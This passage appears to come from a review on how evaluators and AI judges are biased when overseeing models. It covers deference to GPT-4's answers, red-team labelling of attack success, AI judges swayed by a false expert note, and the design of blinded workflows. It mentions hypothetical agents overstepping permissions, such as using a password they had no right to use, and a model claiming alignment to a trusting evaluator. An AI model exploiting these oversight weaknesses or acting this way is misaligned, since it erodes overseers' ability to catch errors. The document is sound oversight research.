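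One possible explanation is that the sources misled them. The questions GPT-4 got wrong may be those where web sources are confusing about the exception that matters or don't mention it, and someone who isn't a surgeon or a lawyer could easily overestimate how good web research is for them.

The other possibility is late deference, in which some participants tried to find the answer themselves, failed, and only then relied on the AI. One participant who could not settle a legal question leaned towards GPT-4's answer because "more often than not, AI is correct". By the estimate above, participants were only about 69% sure after reading GPT-4's answer, less than its record justified. Moving from 69% to 75% through late deference would add 0.30 to the log odds, about two-thirds of the rise on wrong answers, without any biased reading of the evidence. This shift might be automation bias, but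 it would not be confirmation bias.

Other participants' explanations fit Recchia and colleagues' reading better. One, who had found nothing that disputed the AI's answer, wrote, "The only conclusion I could come to was that AI was correct." Another "saw no reasoning that pointed to Option B being the correct answer". The researchers describe this as a common theme. These participants treated finding no contradiction as strong evidence, although they had little chance of recognising one in an unfamiliar field with 20 minutes per question. The researchers chose these quotations as especially clear examples, so the quotations do not show how many participants reasoned this way.

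Neither the instructions nor the pay seems to explain the rise in confidence in wrong answers. Recchia and colleagues describe two waves of the experiment in their extended version. In the first, with 67 people, participants who ran out of ideas were told to spend the rest of the 20 minutes verifying specific claims in GPT-4's answer, which may have encouraged confirmatory searches. In the second, with 39 people, participants could stop early and earned $15 for every correct answer, but their confidence in wrong answers still rose.

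The extended version also reports on ten people who answered the same questions using only web search, without seeing GPT-4's answers. Their average accuracy was 73%, practically the same as with GPT-4, but the spread differed.

| | People | Average accuracy | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's answer and research questions | 53 | 73% | 6 points |
| GPT-4's answer only | 53 | 74% | 4 points |
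| No AI | 10 | 73% | 12 points |

Two of the ten people who didn't see GPT-4's answers got 43 and 42 questions right (90% and 88%), more than any of the 106 who did. Two others got 24 and 28, about what guessing would produce. The scores of people who saw GPT-4's answers cluster just below 75%, as they would if most people ended up agreeing with GPT-4 on most questions. Seeing the answers may have raised the scores of the weakest researchers and lowered those of the strongest. That would be a problem for a developer, who needs the strongest researchers to catch a model's errors.

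The two high scores also count against the idea that the web misled everyone. If these two people's mistakes were spread evenly, each would have judged between ten and eleven of GPT-4's 12 errors correctly. But they could have got as few as seven and six right, which is no better than guessing. With only ten people, who were not part of the random assignment, the true average for unassisted researchers could be from about 64% to 82%.

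A better test would give many people the same 12 wrong answers to research and tell only some of them that the answers came from a model that is usually right. If sources were the problem, confidence would rise in both groups. Participants' screen recordings could also help, since they show the wording of every search. Recchia and colleagues used the best performers' recordings to try to train a model to do research, but did not report whether people's queries were slanted.

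### "Answer if I know, defer if I don't"

These results are much more discouraging than an influential earlier one. Bowman and colleagues (2022) had people answer difficult questions by chatting with an unreliable language model, and found that the participants did better than either the model or people working alone. The researchers credited strategies such as cross-examining the model and asking it for specific facts.

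Recchia and colleagues reexamined the transcripts and found that longer conversations were associated with wrong answers on MMLU, a set of exam-style questions on many subjects. People sent an average of 4.5 messages when they got a question right and 5.6 when they got it wrong, and accuracy was highest when they sent none. A replication by Bowman and colleagues with a stronger model found a wider gap, with 3.6 messages for right answers and 5.8 for wrong ones.

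Recchia and colleagues suggest that many people answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answer on the rest. This can beat both the person and the model without anyone evaluating anything. Compared with always deferring, the gain in accuracy is

*k* × (*c* − *m*),

where *k* is the share of questions the person answers herself, *c* is her accuracy on those, and *m* is the model's accuracy on the same ones. Suppose that she answers 40% of questions herself and gets 92% of them right. With a model that is right 60% of the time, she gains 13 points. With a model that is right 95% of the time, she loses one. The strategy catches only errors on subjects she already knows, and it stops working once the model knows those subjects better than she does.

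The transcripts don't prove that people used this strategy. Hard questions would lead to both longer conversations and more mistakes even if everyone questioned the model skilfully. The study's other task, QuALITY, also doesn't fit this explanation. People had five minutes to answer questions about a long story, which was too little time to read it. Nobody could know the answers in advance, yet people working with the model still did better, and the length of the conversation made no difference (4.53 messages against 4.54). Something other than prior knowledge must have helped on that task, perhaps skimming the story and asking the model about it.

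The 2022 result is therefore weak evidence that chatting with a model is enough to oversee it, particularly now that the leading models have far more knowledge than the ones in that study. In the later experiment, Recchia and colleagues chose topics on which few participants could answer questions unaided, and the advantage disappeared.

### Implicit consultancy

In all these experiments, the person could see the AI's answer. But an evaluator who can only guess the answer may be biased by her guess before any debate or other oversight protocol begins. Recchia and colleagues call this implicit consultancy.

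Their example is an evaluator who has to determine whether a powerful model is telling the truth when it claims to be aligned, meaning that its goals match what its developers intended. She can assume the model will make this claim before anyone shows her its answer. She may be inclined to believe it because the model is so often right about other things, and her employer may also be hoping for a favourable verdict. If this makes her 90% sure at the outset when the evidence justifies only 60%, her odds are 9 to 1 instead of 1.5 to 1, and she needs contrary evidence six times as strong to reach the same level of doubt. The model's record in surgery or law would be a good reason to trust it in those fields, but it is little evidence of whether the model is honest about its own goals.

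Recchia and colleagues did not test implicit consultancy. The closest evidence comes from research on how a model's reputation affects its users. Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026), in *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, had 162 people each work with one of six models, three from OpenAI's GPT family and three from Anthropic's Claude family. Each person first read a page introducing a model, with scores for reasoning, speed and creativity. The page described the model they were about to use for a third of them, a better model from the same family for another third, and a worse one from that family for the rest. Everyone then created an image, wrote a message applying for a sales job and invented funny acronyms with the model's help.

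Before typing anything, people who expected a better model rated its intelligence at 5.46 out of 7, against 4.79 among those who expected a worse one. The gap narrowed after the three tasks but did not close, even though two-thirds of the people with high expectations were assigned the weakest model in the family and two-thirds of those with low expectations were assigned the strongest. If people had judged the models only on their experience using them, those with low expectations should have ended up giving the higher ratings.

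How well the model had met people's expectations predicted how their ratings changed, but the quality of the finished work did not. Each standard deviation increase in how well expectations were met was associated with an improvement of about half a standard deviation in the ratings. Both measures are opinions the same person gave in a single session, so some correlation is unsurprising, and the study can't show that one caused the other.

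People with high expectations also submitted acronyms closer to the model's wording (a similarity of 0.32 on a scale from 0 to 1) than people with low expectations did (0.17). That looks like deference, although the difference in the models they used may have contributed. The quality of the work depended on the model, and what people had read about the model had no detectable effect on it.

The study concerns general impressions of a model, whereas an evaluator has to decide whether a particular answer is right. Its participants had no correct answer to find, and Morabito and colleagues predict that expectations will matter most in open-ended tasks. Still, the study shows that a description alone can change people's opinion of a model, and that an hour or so of direct experience may not reverse this. The researchers recommend that anyone who collects ratings either hide which model people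 are using or measure what people expected of it.

Hiding the model's name would not prevent implicit consultancy if the evaluator can still guess the model's answer, such as when the question is whether a model is aligned. Recchia and colleagues suggest that researchers deliberately create the bias by showing judges the model's usual answer before a debate or other protocol starts. Researchers could then measure whether the protocol can still change the minds of judges who began with the wrong answer.

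## Judging red-team results that an AI has already labelled

An evaluator who red-teams a model usually judges a whole conversation or a long record of an agent's actions. Often, an AI judge (a model instructed to grade other models' outputs) has labelled the transcript before she opens it. That label gives her a first verdict, and she may also have one of her own.

### How a transcript gets its label

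Developers run these tests at a very large scale. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes automated attackers that converse with the model, and a rule that scores each reply on whether it could meaningfully help with a harmful request. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for the more serious kinds of misbehaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Nobody could read all of this closely, so any human check can cover only a sample.

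In *Who Pays the Price?* (2026), a benchmark of attacks on web-browsing agents, an AI judge labelled every run, and people then independently labelled 1,584 of them using the same material and rules. They agreed with the judge on 88% to 91% of runs, depending on the question. For *Defense-as-Skill* (2026), researchers inspected equal numbers of runs that AI judges had labelled as successful and unsuccessful attacks. They agreed with 94% of one judge's labels and 98% of another's, and every error they found was an unsuccessful attack that the judge had labelled successful.

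In other projects, a person reviews the AI's label last and can confirm or overrule it. One practitioner interviewed for *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) described the order as "first using a machine, then using rules, and finally using human eyes".

### "The attack worked" and "the model is safe"

A tester who has spent an afternoon trying to break a model will tend to think the attack worked, especially if her pay depends on it, so her typical error is to count a harmless reply as a failure. A reviewer who has seen the model do well on everything else will tend to think it is safe, so his likely error is to pass a harmful reply.

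Vague criteria make both errors easier. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 76 red-teaming papers and found that 23 gave no definition of harm and only five developed their own. It distinguishes between whether a model did what the request asked and whether its output could cause harm. In one example, a model asked for fake news wrote an absurd story about pirates demanding a victim's underwear. Even if both read the output correctly, the tester can justify calling the attack a success because the model complied, and the reviewer can justify calling it a failure because nobody would believe the story.

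The criterion for a successful attack can change the results a lot. Wan and colleagues ran eight automated evaluators on the same 1,040 outputs, 48 of which a human annotator had labelled as successful attacks. One evaluator, which counts any reply that isn't a refusal, classified 68 as successes, so the reported success rate would be 6.5%. Another, which counts only unambiguous examples of the requested behaviour, classified 33 as successes, which would give a rate of 3.2%.

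Small labelling errors matter more when a developer reports the worst case. In its multi-turn tests, OpenAI counts a success only if the model avoids unsafe help in every one of a set number of attempts. Suppose a reviewer labels 50 attempts at each request and mislabels 1% of harmless replies as unsafe, with each error independent of the others. She would wrongly record a failure for 39% of the requests where the model never gave unsafe help. If she instead missed the only unsafe reply in 50 attempts, she would wrongly record a success.

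Expectations about a model can also distort comparisons. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) gives an example of two models that differ only in how accurately the judge scores their outputs. The judge's uneven errors make attacks appear to succeed 60% of the time on one model and 46% on the other. A human reviewer who trusts one developer more than another could produce the same kind of gap.

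### What is known about human red-teamers

There is very little direct evidence on whether human red-teamers are biased in these ways. No published experiment seems to have compared the verdicts of red-teamers who were shown an AI judge's label with the verdicts of those who weren't. The interview study covered 22 practitioners, including 15 PhD students and three people working in industry. For them, evaluating a response meant deciding whether it was harmful, and therefore whether their own technique had worked. Eight said that people checked some of their results, mostly with no stated criteria for choosing the checkers. The interviews show that testers often judge their own success, but not whether this affects their verdicts.

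*AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) has a little data on human labelling errors. Reviewers re-examined 84 responses on which a human label and an automated verdict differed, without seeing either. They reversed 16 of the 74 human labels that marked the attack as successful and two of the ten that marked it as failed. Both rates are about a fifth, so there is no sign that the original labellers favoured success, though ten cases are too few to be sure.

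### Annotators who see a model's label first

The closest experiments come from other kinds of labelling. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, had 410 crowdworkers mark the themes in excerpts from community conversations. The main set contained 200 excerpts about health and vaccine decisions in New York, with 20 possible themes. Five people labelled each excerpt, and a theme counted if at least three of them chose it. Some groups saw no suggestions, while others saw GPT-4's labels as a plain list, as a list marked as coming from AI, or already highlighted on the form.

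| | No suggestions | GPT-4's labels shown |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 labels that a majority also chose | 40% | 81–87% |
| GPT-4 labels that all five people chose | 8% | 28–38% |
| GPT-4's measured performance (F1) | 0.47 | 0.79 |

F1 is a score from 0 to 1 that combines the share of the model's labels that are correct with the share of the correct labels that it finds. GPT-4's labels stayed the same, but its score rose because the people who set the standard had moved their labels closer to GPT-4's. The same procedure with Llama 3.1's labels raised Llama's score from 0.44 to 0.79. Marking the suggestions as coming from AI made little difference.

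People who saw GPT-4's suggestions were more confident, but they weren't faster. They spent an average of 66 to 79 seconds on each excerpt, compared with 54 seconds for people who saw no suggestions, though they also had to answer an extra question about how helpful the suggestions were. Both groups failed simple comprehension checks about equally often, so those who saw suggestions had not stopped reading.

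Some of the shift may have been an improvement. With 20 themes to consider, people working alone will overlook some, and the study had no correct answers to check either group against. *WhoSaidIt* (2026), whose annotators saw a model's labels only after giving their own, reports several cases in which the model was right about something they had missed. But even if the suggestions helped, labels that GPT-4 influenced can't be used to measure its performance independently. Similarly, developers will probably overestimate an AI judge's accuracy if they estimate it from reviewers who have seen the judge's verdicts.

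The size of the effect may not carry over to red-teaming. The themes were subjective, and Schroeder and colleagues expect that specialists might resist suggestions better than crowdworkers. A red-teamer with clear rules and a record of what an agent did has more to base her judgment on than the crowdworkers had, but on borderline questions of harm she may not.

### AI judges and one false note

Someone else's first verdict can also influence AI judges. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) tested judges that could check the facts for themselves, for example by running code, querying databases or searching the web. Each judge received the full record of an AI agent's attempt at a task. The tasks came from five datasets, and automatic checks supplied the correct verdicts.

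Each judge assessed about 980 attempts three times, and the researchers took its majority answer on each attempt as its verdict. They then repeated the process with a sentence added to the prompt, stating that a domain expert had already reviewed the attempt and confidently reached the opposite conclusion. The conclusion attributed to the expert was therefore correct only when the judge's first verdict had been wrong.

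| Judge | Correct verdicts overturned | Wrong verdicts corrected | Accuracy without the note | Accuracy with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 38% | 65% | 76% | 62% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 28% | 42% | 71% | 63% |
| Qwen3-235B | 24% | 46% | 72% | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 11% | 33% | 75% | 75% |

The paper's headline figure is that a false note overturned up to 40% of correct verdicts, which matches the rate for the most affected judge. Across individual pairs of judge and dataset, the rate ranged from 3% to 77%.

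Every judge changed its verdict more readily when it had been wrong, so its own investigation must have had some influence. Listening to an expert can also be reasonable, particularly for a judge that is wrong a quarter of the time. The way the judges reached their new verdicts is better evidence of bias than the changes themselves. Brown and colleagues describe three ways the judges went wrong.

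**Deferring after a correct check.** One judge confirmed that an agent had moved all 200 customer records into a database, as the task required, but failed the agent anyway, writing, "I defer to the expert's judgment with moderate confidence." Deferring after a correct check accounted for 75% of the harmful changes by Opus and 67% of those by Sonnet.

**Inventing support.** Another judge confirmed that an agent had sorted nine files into the right folders. It then decided that the agent had worked in a backup copy and that a hidden test would check a different folder, although it had already established that the agent's folder was the one being evaluated.

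A note that the work is complete can lead a judge to stop checking early. In one case, an agent was supposed to analyse about 300,000 employee records but instead analysed a 12-row table it had created. Without a note, the judge counted the real records and scored the work 25 out of 100 for completeness. With a note that the work was complete, the judge saw the real tables listed but never counted their rows, and gave a score of 95.

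A panel of three AI models sorted the harmful changes into these groups. To check its labels, three people independently classified 97 of the changes without seeing them. By majority vote, they attributed 73% to deference, 18% to stopping early and 9% to invention. The panel had attributed almost three times as many to invention.

Brown and colleagues call all of this confirmation bias, but deferring after a correct check is closer to automation bias, except that the judge defers to an expert instead of a machine. Inventing support and stopping early are better examples of confirmation bias, because in those cases the note changes how the judge searches for or interprets evidence.

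More investigation did not clearly help. The two Claude judges changed correct verdicts more often when they had taken more steps, while the other two judges did so less often. But the researchers didn't control the number of steps, and difficult cases may lead to both more steps and more changes.

Even a weaker note, beginning "I only skimmed this quickly", overturned 11% of correct verdicts on average. In a separate test, the researchers gave Sonnet notes claiming that an attempt contained certain types of error. Of the claimed types it had not previously marked, Sonnet accepted 80% when the claim came from a domain expert and 38% when it came from an earlier AI judge. Asking Sonnet to check for the errors had much less effect than asserting that they were there.

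A reviewer of red-team results could count a tester's opinion twice. Suppose a tester adds the comment "got it to comply" to a transcript, and the AI judge reads the comment and labels the attack a success. A reviewer who sees both may take them for independent opinions, when the label partly repeats the comment. Removing testers' comments before the AI judge sees the transcript would prevent this.

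### How far the remedies helped

Brown and colleagues tried four remedies on Sonnet. The last column of the table is based on the assumptions that the judge would have been right on 75 of 100 attempts and that a note contradicts every verdict.

| Remedy | Correct verdicts overturned | Wrong verdicts corrected | Net change in correct verdicts per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18% | 30% | −6 |
| Instruction not to defer to earlier verdicts | 5% | 12% | −1 |
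| Checklist requiring evidence for each requirement | 16% | 19% | −7 |
| Guidance distilled from the judge's past work | 8% | 13% | −3 |
| Second pass to audit "fail" verdicts | 16% | 29% | −5 |

The one-line instruction worked best here because three-quarters of the notes are false, although it also prevented more than half of the useful corrections. Telling the judge to disregard notes from an expert who was usually right could make it less accurate. The researchers also knew what kind of note to defend against when they wrote the instruction, so it might do worse against an unexpected kind.

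### Matching the answer instead of checking the steps

An AI judge can also form a first verdict by solving the problem itself. In *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026) had nine reasoning models grade solutions to maths problems that reached the right answer through a faulty argument. Some solutions had steps missing or in the wrong order, some were circular, and some relied on information the problem didn't give. The models could solve at least 94.7% of the problems themselves, but they caught between 25% (OpenAI's o1) and 83% (Claude Fable 5) of the faulty solutions. When the answer was also wrong, every model caught at least 97%.

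The models' written reasoning suggests that this happened because they often solved the problem first, saw that the answers matched, and then overlooked or excused the faulty step. With four open-weight models, the researchers took faulty solutions that a model had passed and added one to the final answer, leaving the rest unchanged. The models reversed 51% to 87% of their verdicts. A solution with a wrong answer should fail anyway, so this shows how much the answer influences the verdict, but not that the correct answer had kept the models from noticing the original fault.

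Judging an output only by comparing its result with one's own would be a problem in red-teaming, where the steps can matter more than the result. An agent might complete its task correctly by using a password it had no permission to use, and a judge with this habit would pass it. Sun and colleagues tested only maths, so it is not known whether judges make this mistake with agents' transcripts.

### When the person and the AI judge share a bias

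Sun and colleagues also tested 195 people, who caught 75% of the faulty solutions. But when the fault was a missing step, they did little better than chance, and all the models did poorly too. A person checking the AI judge's work would therefore add little for such faults, just as an assistant adds little when it makes the same mistakes as the evaluator.

A person and an AI judge can also be biased in the same direction. In the audits for *Defense-as-Skill*, the AI judges erred only by wrongly counting attacks as successes. A tester who hopes her attack worked is less likely to correct that kind of error than a reviewer who expects the model to be safe. The tester would be the better check on a judge that tends to miss harmful replies.

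A second AI judge may not be independent of the first either. In Schroeder and colleagues' experiment, Llama's labels matched GPT-4's better (F1 of 0.62) than either model's matched those of people who had seen no suggestions (0.44 and 0.47). The two models may have been right where the people were wrong, but they may also have misapplied the themes in the same way.

*AI Security Leaderboard* rechecked only the responses on which the person and the automated evaluator had differed, so it could not find errors that they shared. Disagreement is a better guide to errors when the judges have different weaknesses. The eight evaluators that Wan and colleagues compared gave the same verdict on all but 112 of the 1,040 outputs, and those 112 included 39 of the 48 attacks that the human annotator had counted as successful. One evaluator missed only three of the 48, so at most three were missed by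 all eight. But the 48 are one person's labels, and Wan and colleagues point out that an annotator may accept an invented claim about an unfamiliar country as plausible. If the annotator and all eight evaluators missed the same harmful reply, it would be in neither the 112 nor the 48.

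## Deciding before consulting the tool, and hiding the model's answer

An evaluator who sees an AI tool's verdict before forming her own may adopt it. A developer can prevent that by making her record her verdict first, but she may then defend it even when the tool's verdict is different and correct. No published experiment seems to have compared the two orders for people rating AI outputs, so most of the evidence comes from medicine, mock trials and everyday tasks.

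### What happens when people decide first

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, asked 199 people to look at pictures of meals, pick the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and choose a substitute. A simulated AI gave advice that was right 75% of the time. Some participants saw the advice and an explanation immediately. Others used one of three "cognitive forcing" designs, meant to make people think before they accept advice. These participants either decided first and could then revise, waited 30 seconds for the advice, or saw it only if they asked.

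| Share who picked the right ingredient | No AI | Advice shown immediately | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Advice right (estimated) | 40% | 72% | 67% |
| All questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |

The middle row can be calculated from the other two, since a quarter of the advice was wrong. The "no AI" column shows how people did on the same questions without advice. The forcing designs made people much better at resisting bad advice, though they still did worse than people who never saw it. The designs also made people slightly worse at using good advice, a drawback that *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) also points out. Overall accuracy hardly changed.

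Buçinca and colleagues pooled the three designs and found no significant differences among them, so a 30-second wait may work as well as deciding first. Even so, later papers often cite this experiment as evidence for deciding first.

Whether a forcing design pays off depends on how good the advice is. If it raises accuracy by *g* when the advice is wrong and lowers it by *l* when the advice is right, it raises overall accuracy only if the advice is right less often than

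*g* / (*g* + *l*).

With the figures above, *g* is 19 points and *l* is 5, so the limit is 79%. If these effects stayed the same with an AI that is right 95% of the time, the design would catch about one more error per 100 questions and lose about five right answers. That could be worthwhile for an overseer only if missing an error is at least five times as bad as rejecting a right answer.

In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) tested whether it helps to decide before seeing the AI's answer. Nineteen veterinary radiologists checked 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings. Eleven saw the AI's conclusions along with each image, while eight recorded a provisional diagnosis first. The researchers trusted the correct answers most for the findings on which they expected experts to agree most. On those findings, the radiologists who decided first were right more often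 when the AI was wrong (66% against 62%) and less often when it was right (94% against 96%). With so few radiologists, the first difference could easily be chance.

The radiologists who decided first changed only 70 of their 10,560 provisional answers after seeing the AI's, or about 5% of those that disagreed with it. They should have changed far more. Each finding was either present or absent, so one side was right in every disagreement. The AI was right on 94% of findings and these radiologists on 90%, and they agreed on 89%, so the AI was right in about two-thirds of their disagreements. The radiologists may have kept their answers to defend their diagnoses or, as Fogliato and colleagues also suggest, because reopening a finished case takes effort.

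Deciding first took about as long, at an average of 191 seconds per image against 189, but it lowered radiologists' opinion of the AI. Those who decided first called it useful for 17% of images, compared with 36% in the other group, and gave it 2.5 out of 7 for speeding up their work, compared with 4.2. When they reported a finding that the AI had not flagged, they also wanted a colleague's opinion less often, 6% of the time against 11%. If evaluators behave the same way, a developer who relies on them to refer doubtful cases will receive fewer referrals.

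### A good first verdict can still be lost

In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) had 150 people in Spain judge three defendants from witness statements. A fictitious AI was right about the first two defendants and wrong about the third. Of the people who judged the third defendant before seeing the AI's assessment, 66% were right, compared with 37% of those who saw it first.

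The group that decided first had not yet seen the wrong advice, so that comparison shows how much harm the advice did, not whether deciding first prevents it. After seeing the advice, only 43% of that group gave the right verdict, compared with 34% of the other group after the same advice, and the difference was not significant. The wrong advice more often left people unsure than persuaded them. Of the 74 who had decided first, 10 ended up agreeing with the AI's verdict and 32 chose "medium" probability of guilt.

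Seeing the AI's assessment first helped when the AI was right. Among people who saw it first, 63% judged both of the other defendants correctly, compared with 35% of those who judged without it. A second experiment, with 260 people and clearer testimony, again found that wrong advice made judgments worse. When the witnesses pointed to innocence and the AI to guilt, people who had seen the AI's assessment rated the defendant's guilt at 28 out of 100, compared with 18 for people who had not yet seen it.

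A developer should therefore keep the first verdict as well as the final one. When the AI was wrong, the first verdicts were better than the final ones. With both, the developer can also calculate how often people drop their first answer for the AI's, which *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) calls the switch fraction.

Other attempts to reduce reliance by changing when people see advice have had mixed results. Fogliato and colleagues cite one earlier experiment in which deciding first gave marginal gains and another in which it made no difference. *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes a study of 373 people judging psychiatric patients' risk of violence, in which three forcing designs failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations. In *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026), 80 people judged whether pairs of photographs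 showed the same person, with advice from an AI that was right 92.5% of the time. Letting people ask for the advice instead of always showing it made no difference overall. When advice came only on request, people did slightly worse if the AI was right and somewhat better if it was wrong, though the improvement was not significant.

How much people revise their answers also varies a lot between studies. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports that in a pathology task people moved about halfway from their independent assessments towards the AI's, whether or not this made them more accurate. The veterinary radiologists hardly moved. A developer therefore can't assume that evaluators who commit to an answer first will stick to it, or that they will readily change it.

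In the main oversight experiment by Recchia and colleagues, all participants stated a probability before seeing GPT-4's answer, but they still became more confident in its wrong answers. No group saw the answer first for comparison, so stating a probability may have helped somewhat. But few participants knew the subjects of the questions, and someone who starts at 50% has not formed a judgment to stick to.

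### A language model that sees the first verdict

*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) is the most relevant trial of the two orders with a language model. Seventy US physicians worked through written cases with a customised version of GPT-4. One group saw the model's analysis before giving their own. The other group answered first, pasted their answers into the chat along with the case, and could then revise.

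| | AI first | Physician first |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 85% | 82% |
| Average time per case | 631 seconds | 688 seconds |
| Enjoyed working with the tool | 96% | 98% |

Neither the difference in score nor the difference in time was significant. But on final diagnoses and next steps, the group that saw the AI first scored 8.9 points higher (p = 0.026). Physicians who answered first scored 75% before they consulted the AI, so they benefited from it, and they liked it as much as the others did. The trial has no separate results for good and bad advice, and GPT-4 alone scored about 87%, so the trial provides little evidence about how well either order protects people from a model's errors.

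In the trial, GPT-4 also tended to repeat the physician's diagnoses when it had seen them, a problem that the radiologists' image model could not have had. The researchers had instructed GPT-4 to analyse each case independently before considering the physician's answers. In a sample of 29 cases where the physician had answered first, its list of diagnoses included all three of the physician's in 48% of cases. In 29 matched cases where GPT-4 had not seen any answers, its list included all three of another physician's diagnoses in only 3%. Some of this extra agreement may have been sensible, since a physician's opinion is evidence, but GPT-4 did not give the independent second opinion it had been asked for.

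*The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy* (2026) suggests that this kind of copying does harm. People ranked items for a survival scenario and then consulted an assistant. The more of a person's mistakes the assistant repeated, the worse its advice was and the less accurate the person's final ranking was. Harder scenarios might have led both the person and the assistant to make more mistakes, although the analysis accounted for differences between scenarios.

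The developer's software can prevent this by storing the evaluator's first verdict separately and sending the assistant only a neutral question. Telling the assistant to ignore the verdict is not enough, as GPT-4's behavior showed.

### Hiding the model's answer

Blinding means withholding information that could bias a judgment. A developer could hide which answer the overseen model gave, who built the model, or what an earlier reviewer decided.

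Hiding the answer is simple when a question has two options, because the evaluator can see both without knowing which one the model chose. The developer must also hide the model's explanation, because it supports one of the options. In fact-checking, someone can turn the sentence under review into a question. For example, "Asian elephants were the first non-primates to recognise themselves in a mirror" becomes "Which non-primates were the first to recognise themselves in a mirror?" The evaluator answers the question before she sees the sentence. Hiding the answer won't help when she can guess what the model said, the problem of implicit consultancy.

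Morabito and colleagues found that people form expectations about a model from a description of it, and hiding the developer's name addresses those expectations. Everett and colleagues similarly had graders score answers without knowing whether a physician or the AI had written them. An experienced rater may still recognise a model by its style.

The case for hiding earlier verdicts is stronger. Visible labels considerably shifted the judgments of Schroeder and colleagues' crowdworkers, and one false note easily swayed AI judges. Hiding a label also takes almost no effort.

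A good model's answer is evidence, and hiding it deprives the evaluator of that evidence, but the developer can add it back later. Suppose an evaluator starts at even odds, researches the question without seeing the model's answer, and puts the chance that the elephant sentence is true at 40%, or odds of 2 to 3. If the model is right 75% of the time on such questions, the fact that it wrote the sentence multiplies the odds by 3, giving 2 to 1, or 67%. This counts the model's record only once, because her 40% didn't depend on its answer. But 67% is too high if she and the model relied on the same website.

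### Sequential unmasking in forensic science

Forensic scientists have a similar problem. An examiner who compares a smudged fingerprint from a crime scene with a suspect's clear one may start to see the suspect's features in the smudge. In *Sequential unmasking* (2008), Krane and colleagues proposed that DNA analysts interpret the crime-scene sample and write down their conclusions before they see the suspect's profile. Dror and colleagues (2015) extended the idea to other kinds of comparison as "linear sequential unmasking". Examiners record their analysis of the crime-scene evidence, and their confidence in it, before they see the reference material. They may revise that analysis afterwards, within limits, but must document each change.

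Dror, Charlton and Péron (2006) gave each of five fingerprint experts a pair of prints that the same expert had declared a match about five years earlier. They told the experts that the prints were from a notorious FBI misidentification, which implied that they did not match. Three experts said that the prints did not match, one said there was too little information to decide, and one stood by the match. The study had no comparison group, so some of the changes may have been ordinary inconsistency.

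Dror and Hampikian (2011) used a DNA mixture from a real rape case. The original analysts, who knew about the case, had concluded that a suspect could not be excluded as a contributor. Of 17 other analysts who saw the DNA evidence without the case details, one agreed, four called the evidence inconclusive and 12 excluded him. The 17 worked in a different laboratory, whose standards may have differed. Both studies suggest that context can sway experts, but neither tests whether sequential unmasking produces more accurate conclusions.

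The main objection is that some of the withheld context may be relevant. A fingerprint examiner may need to know what surface a print came from, and a pathologist may need a patient's history. Fogliato and colleagues acknowledge that their radiologists lacked the clinical notes they would normally have, and might have behaved differently with them. Supporters of sequential unmasking reply that it controls when examiners learn something, and that examiners should get whatever information the task requires. Dror and Kukucka (2021) suggest ordering information by how objective, relevant and potentially biasing it is.

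Evaluators of AI also need to separate relevant information from irrelevant information. They need the date of a response to check a claim about who holds a record, and an agent's log to check its claim that it ran a test. They don't need to know which company built the agent, because that has no bearing on whether the test ran.

### Telling evaluators to consider the opposite

Adding an instruction is much easier than introducing a new workflow. In *Considering the Opposite* (1984), Lord, Lepper and Preston repeated the earlier death-penalty experiment with two kinds of instruction. Telling people to be fair and unbiased made little difference, but the bias largely disappeared when people were told to ask themselves whether they would have judged a study's methods the same way if it had found the opposite result. In a second experiment, people who were testing an impression of someone's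 personality chose less one-sided questions when the researchers drew their attention to the opposite possibility.

This instruction gives people something specific to do. An evaluator who has accepted a web page because it says elephants came first can ask whether she would have trusted the same page if it had said dolphins. If not, she has been too lenient. This only helps her assess sources she has found, so she could still miss others.

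Leung and Urminsky's caffeine results are encouraging, because asking people to imagine the opposite search halved the effect of a slanted search. But that study and the death-penalty experiment both measured opinions, with no correct answer. In the closest test with known answers, Elsweiler and colleagues' search tips did not significantly improve the sources people found.

*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) is closer to AI oversight. Its 214 participants reviewed an AI's plan for a writing task and then its draft. Before seeing the draft, some answered questions about the plan's hidden assumptions, some answered "what if" questions about changing a key step, and some answered both. The questions about assumptions reduced over-reliance the most, without adding to mental effort. Participants thought the "what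 if" questions were more helpful, so a developer shouldn't choose questions by asking evaluators which they prefer. Answering both kinds seemed no better, and possibly worse.

An instruction can reduce bias when it asks for a specific mental step, but there is no good evidence that an instruction alone helps evaluators catch a model's factual errors. Timing may matter too. Buçinca and colleagues cite clinical studies in which prompting doctors at the moment of decision improved diagnosis more than teaching them about bias beforehand. This suggests putting the prompt on the rating form as well as in the training manual.

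### An order of steps for checking a fact

The procedure below combines these ideas and applies them to the sentence about elephants, using the rating labels from Jain and colleagues' task. Nobody has tested the whole sequence.

| Step | What to record | Evidence for it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. A colleague or a program turns the sentence into a neutral question and hides the model's name and any earlier ratings. | The question, and what the evaluator can't see | Inferred from forensic science and from experiments on visible labels |
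| 2. The evaluator answers the question from memory, or says that she doesn't know. | Her answer and how likely she thinks it is to be right | Tested in medicine and mock trials, with mixed results; the "don't know" option is inferred |
| 3. She sees the sentence and gives a first verdict. | "Accurate", "Inaccurate" or another label, with a probability | Recchia and colleagues recorded probabilities before and after people saw the AI's answer, but did not test whether this helps |
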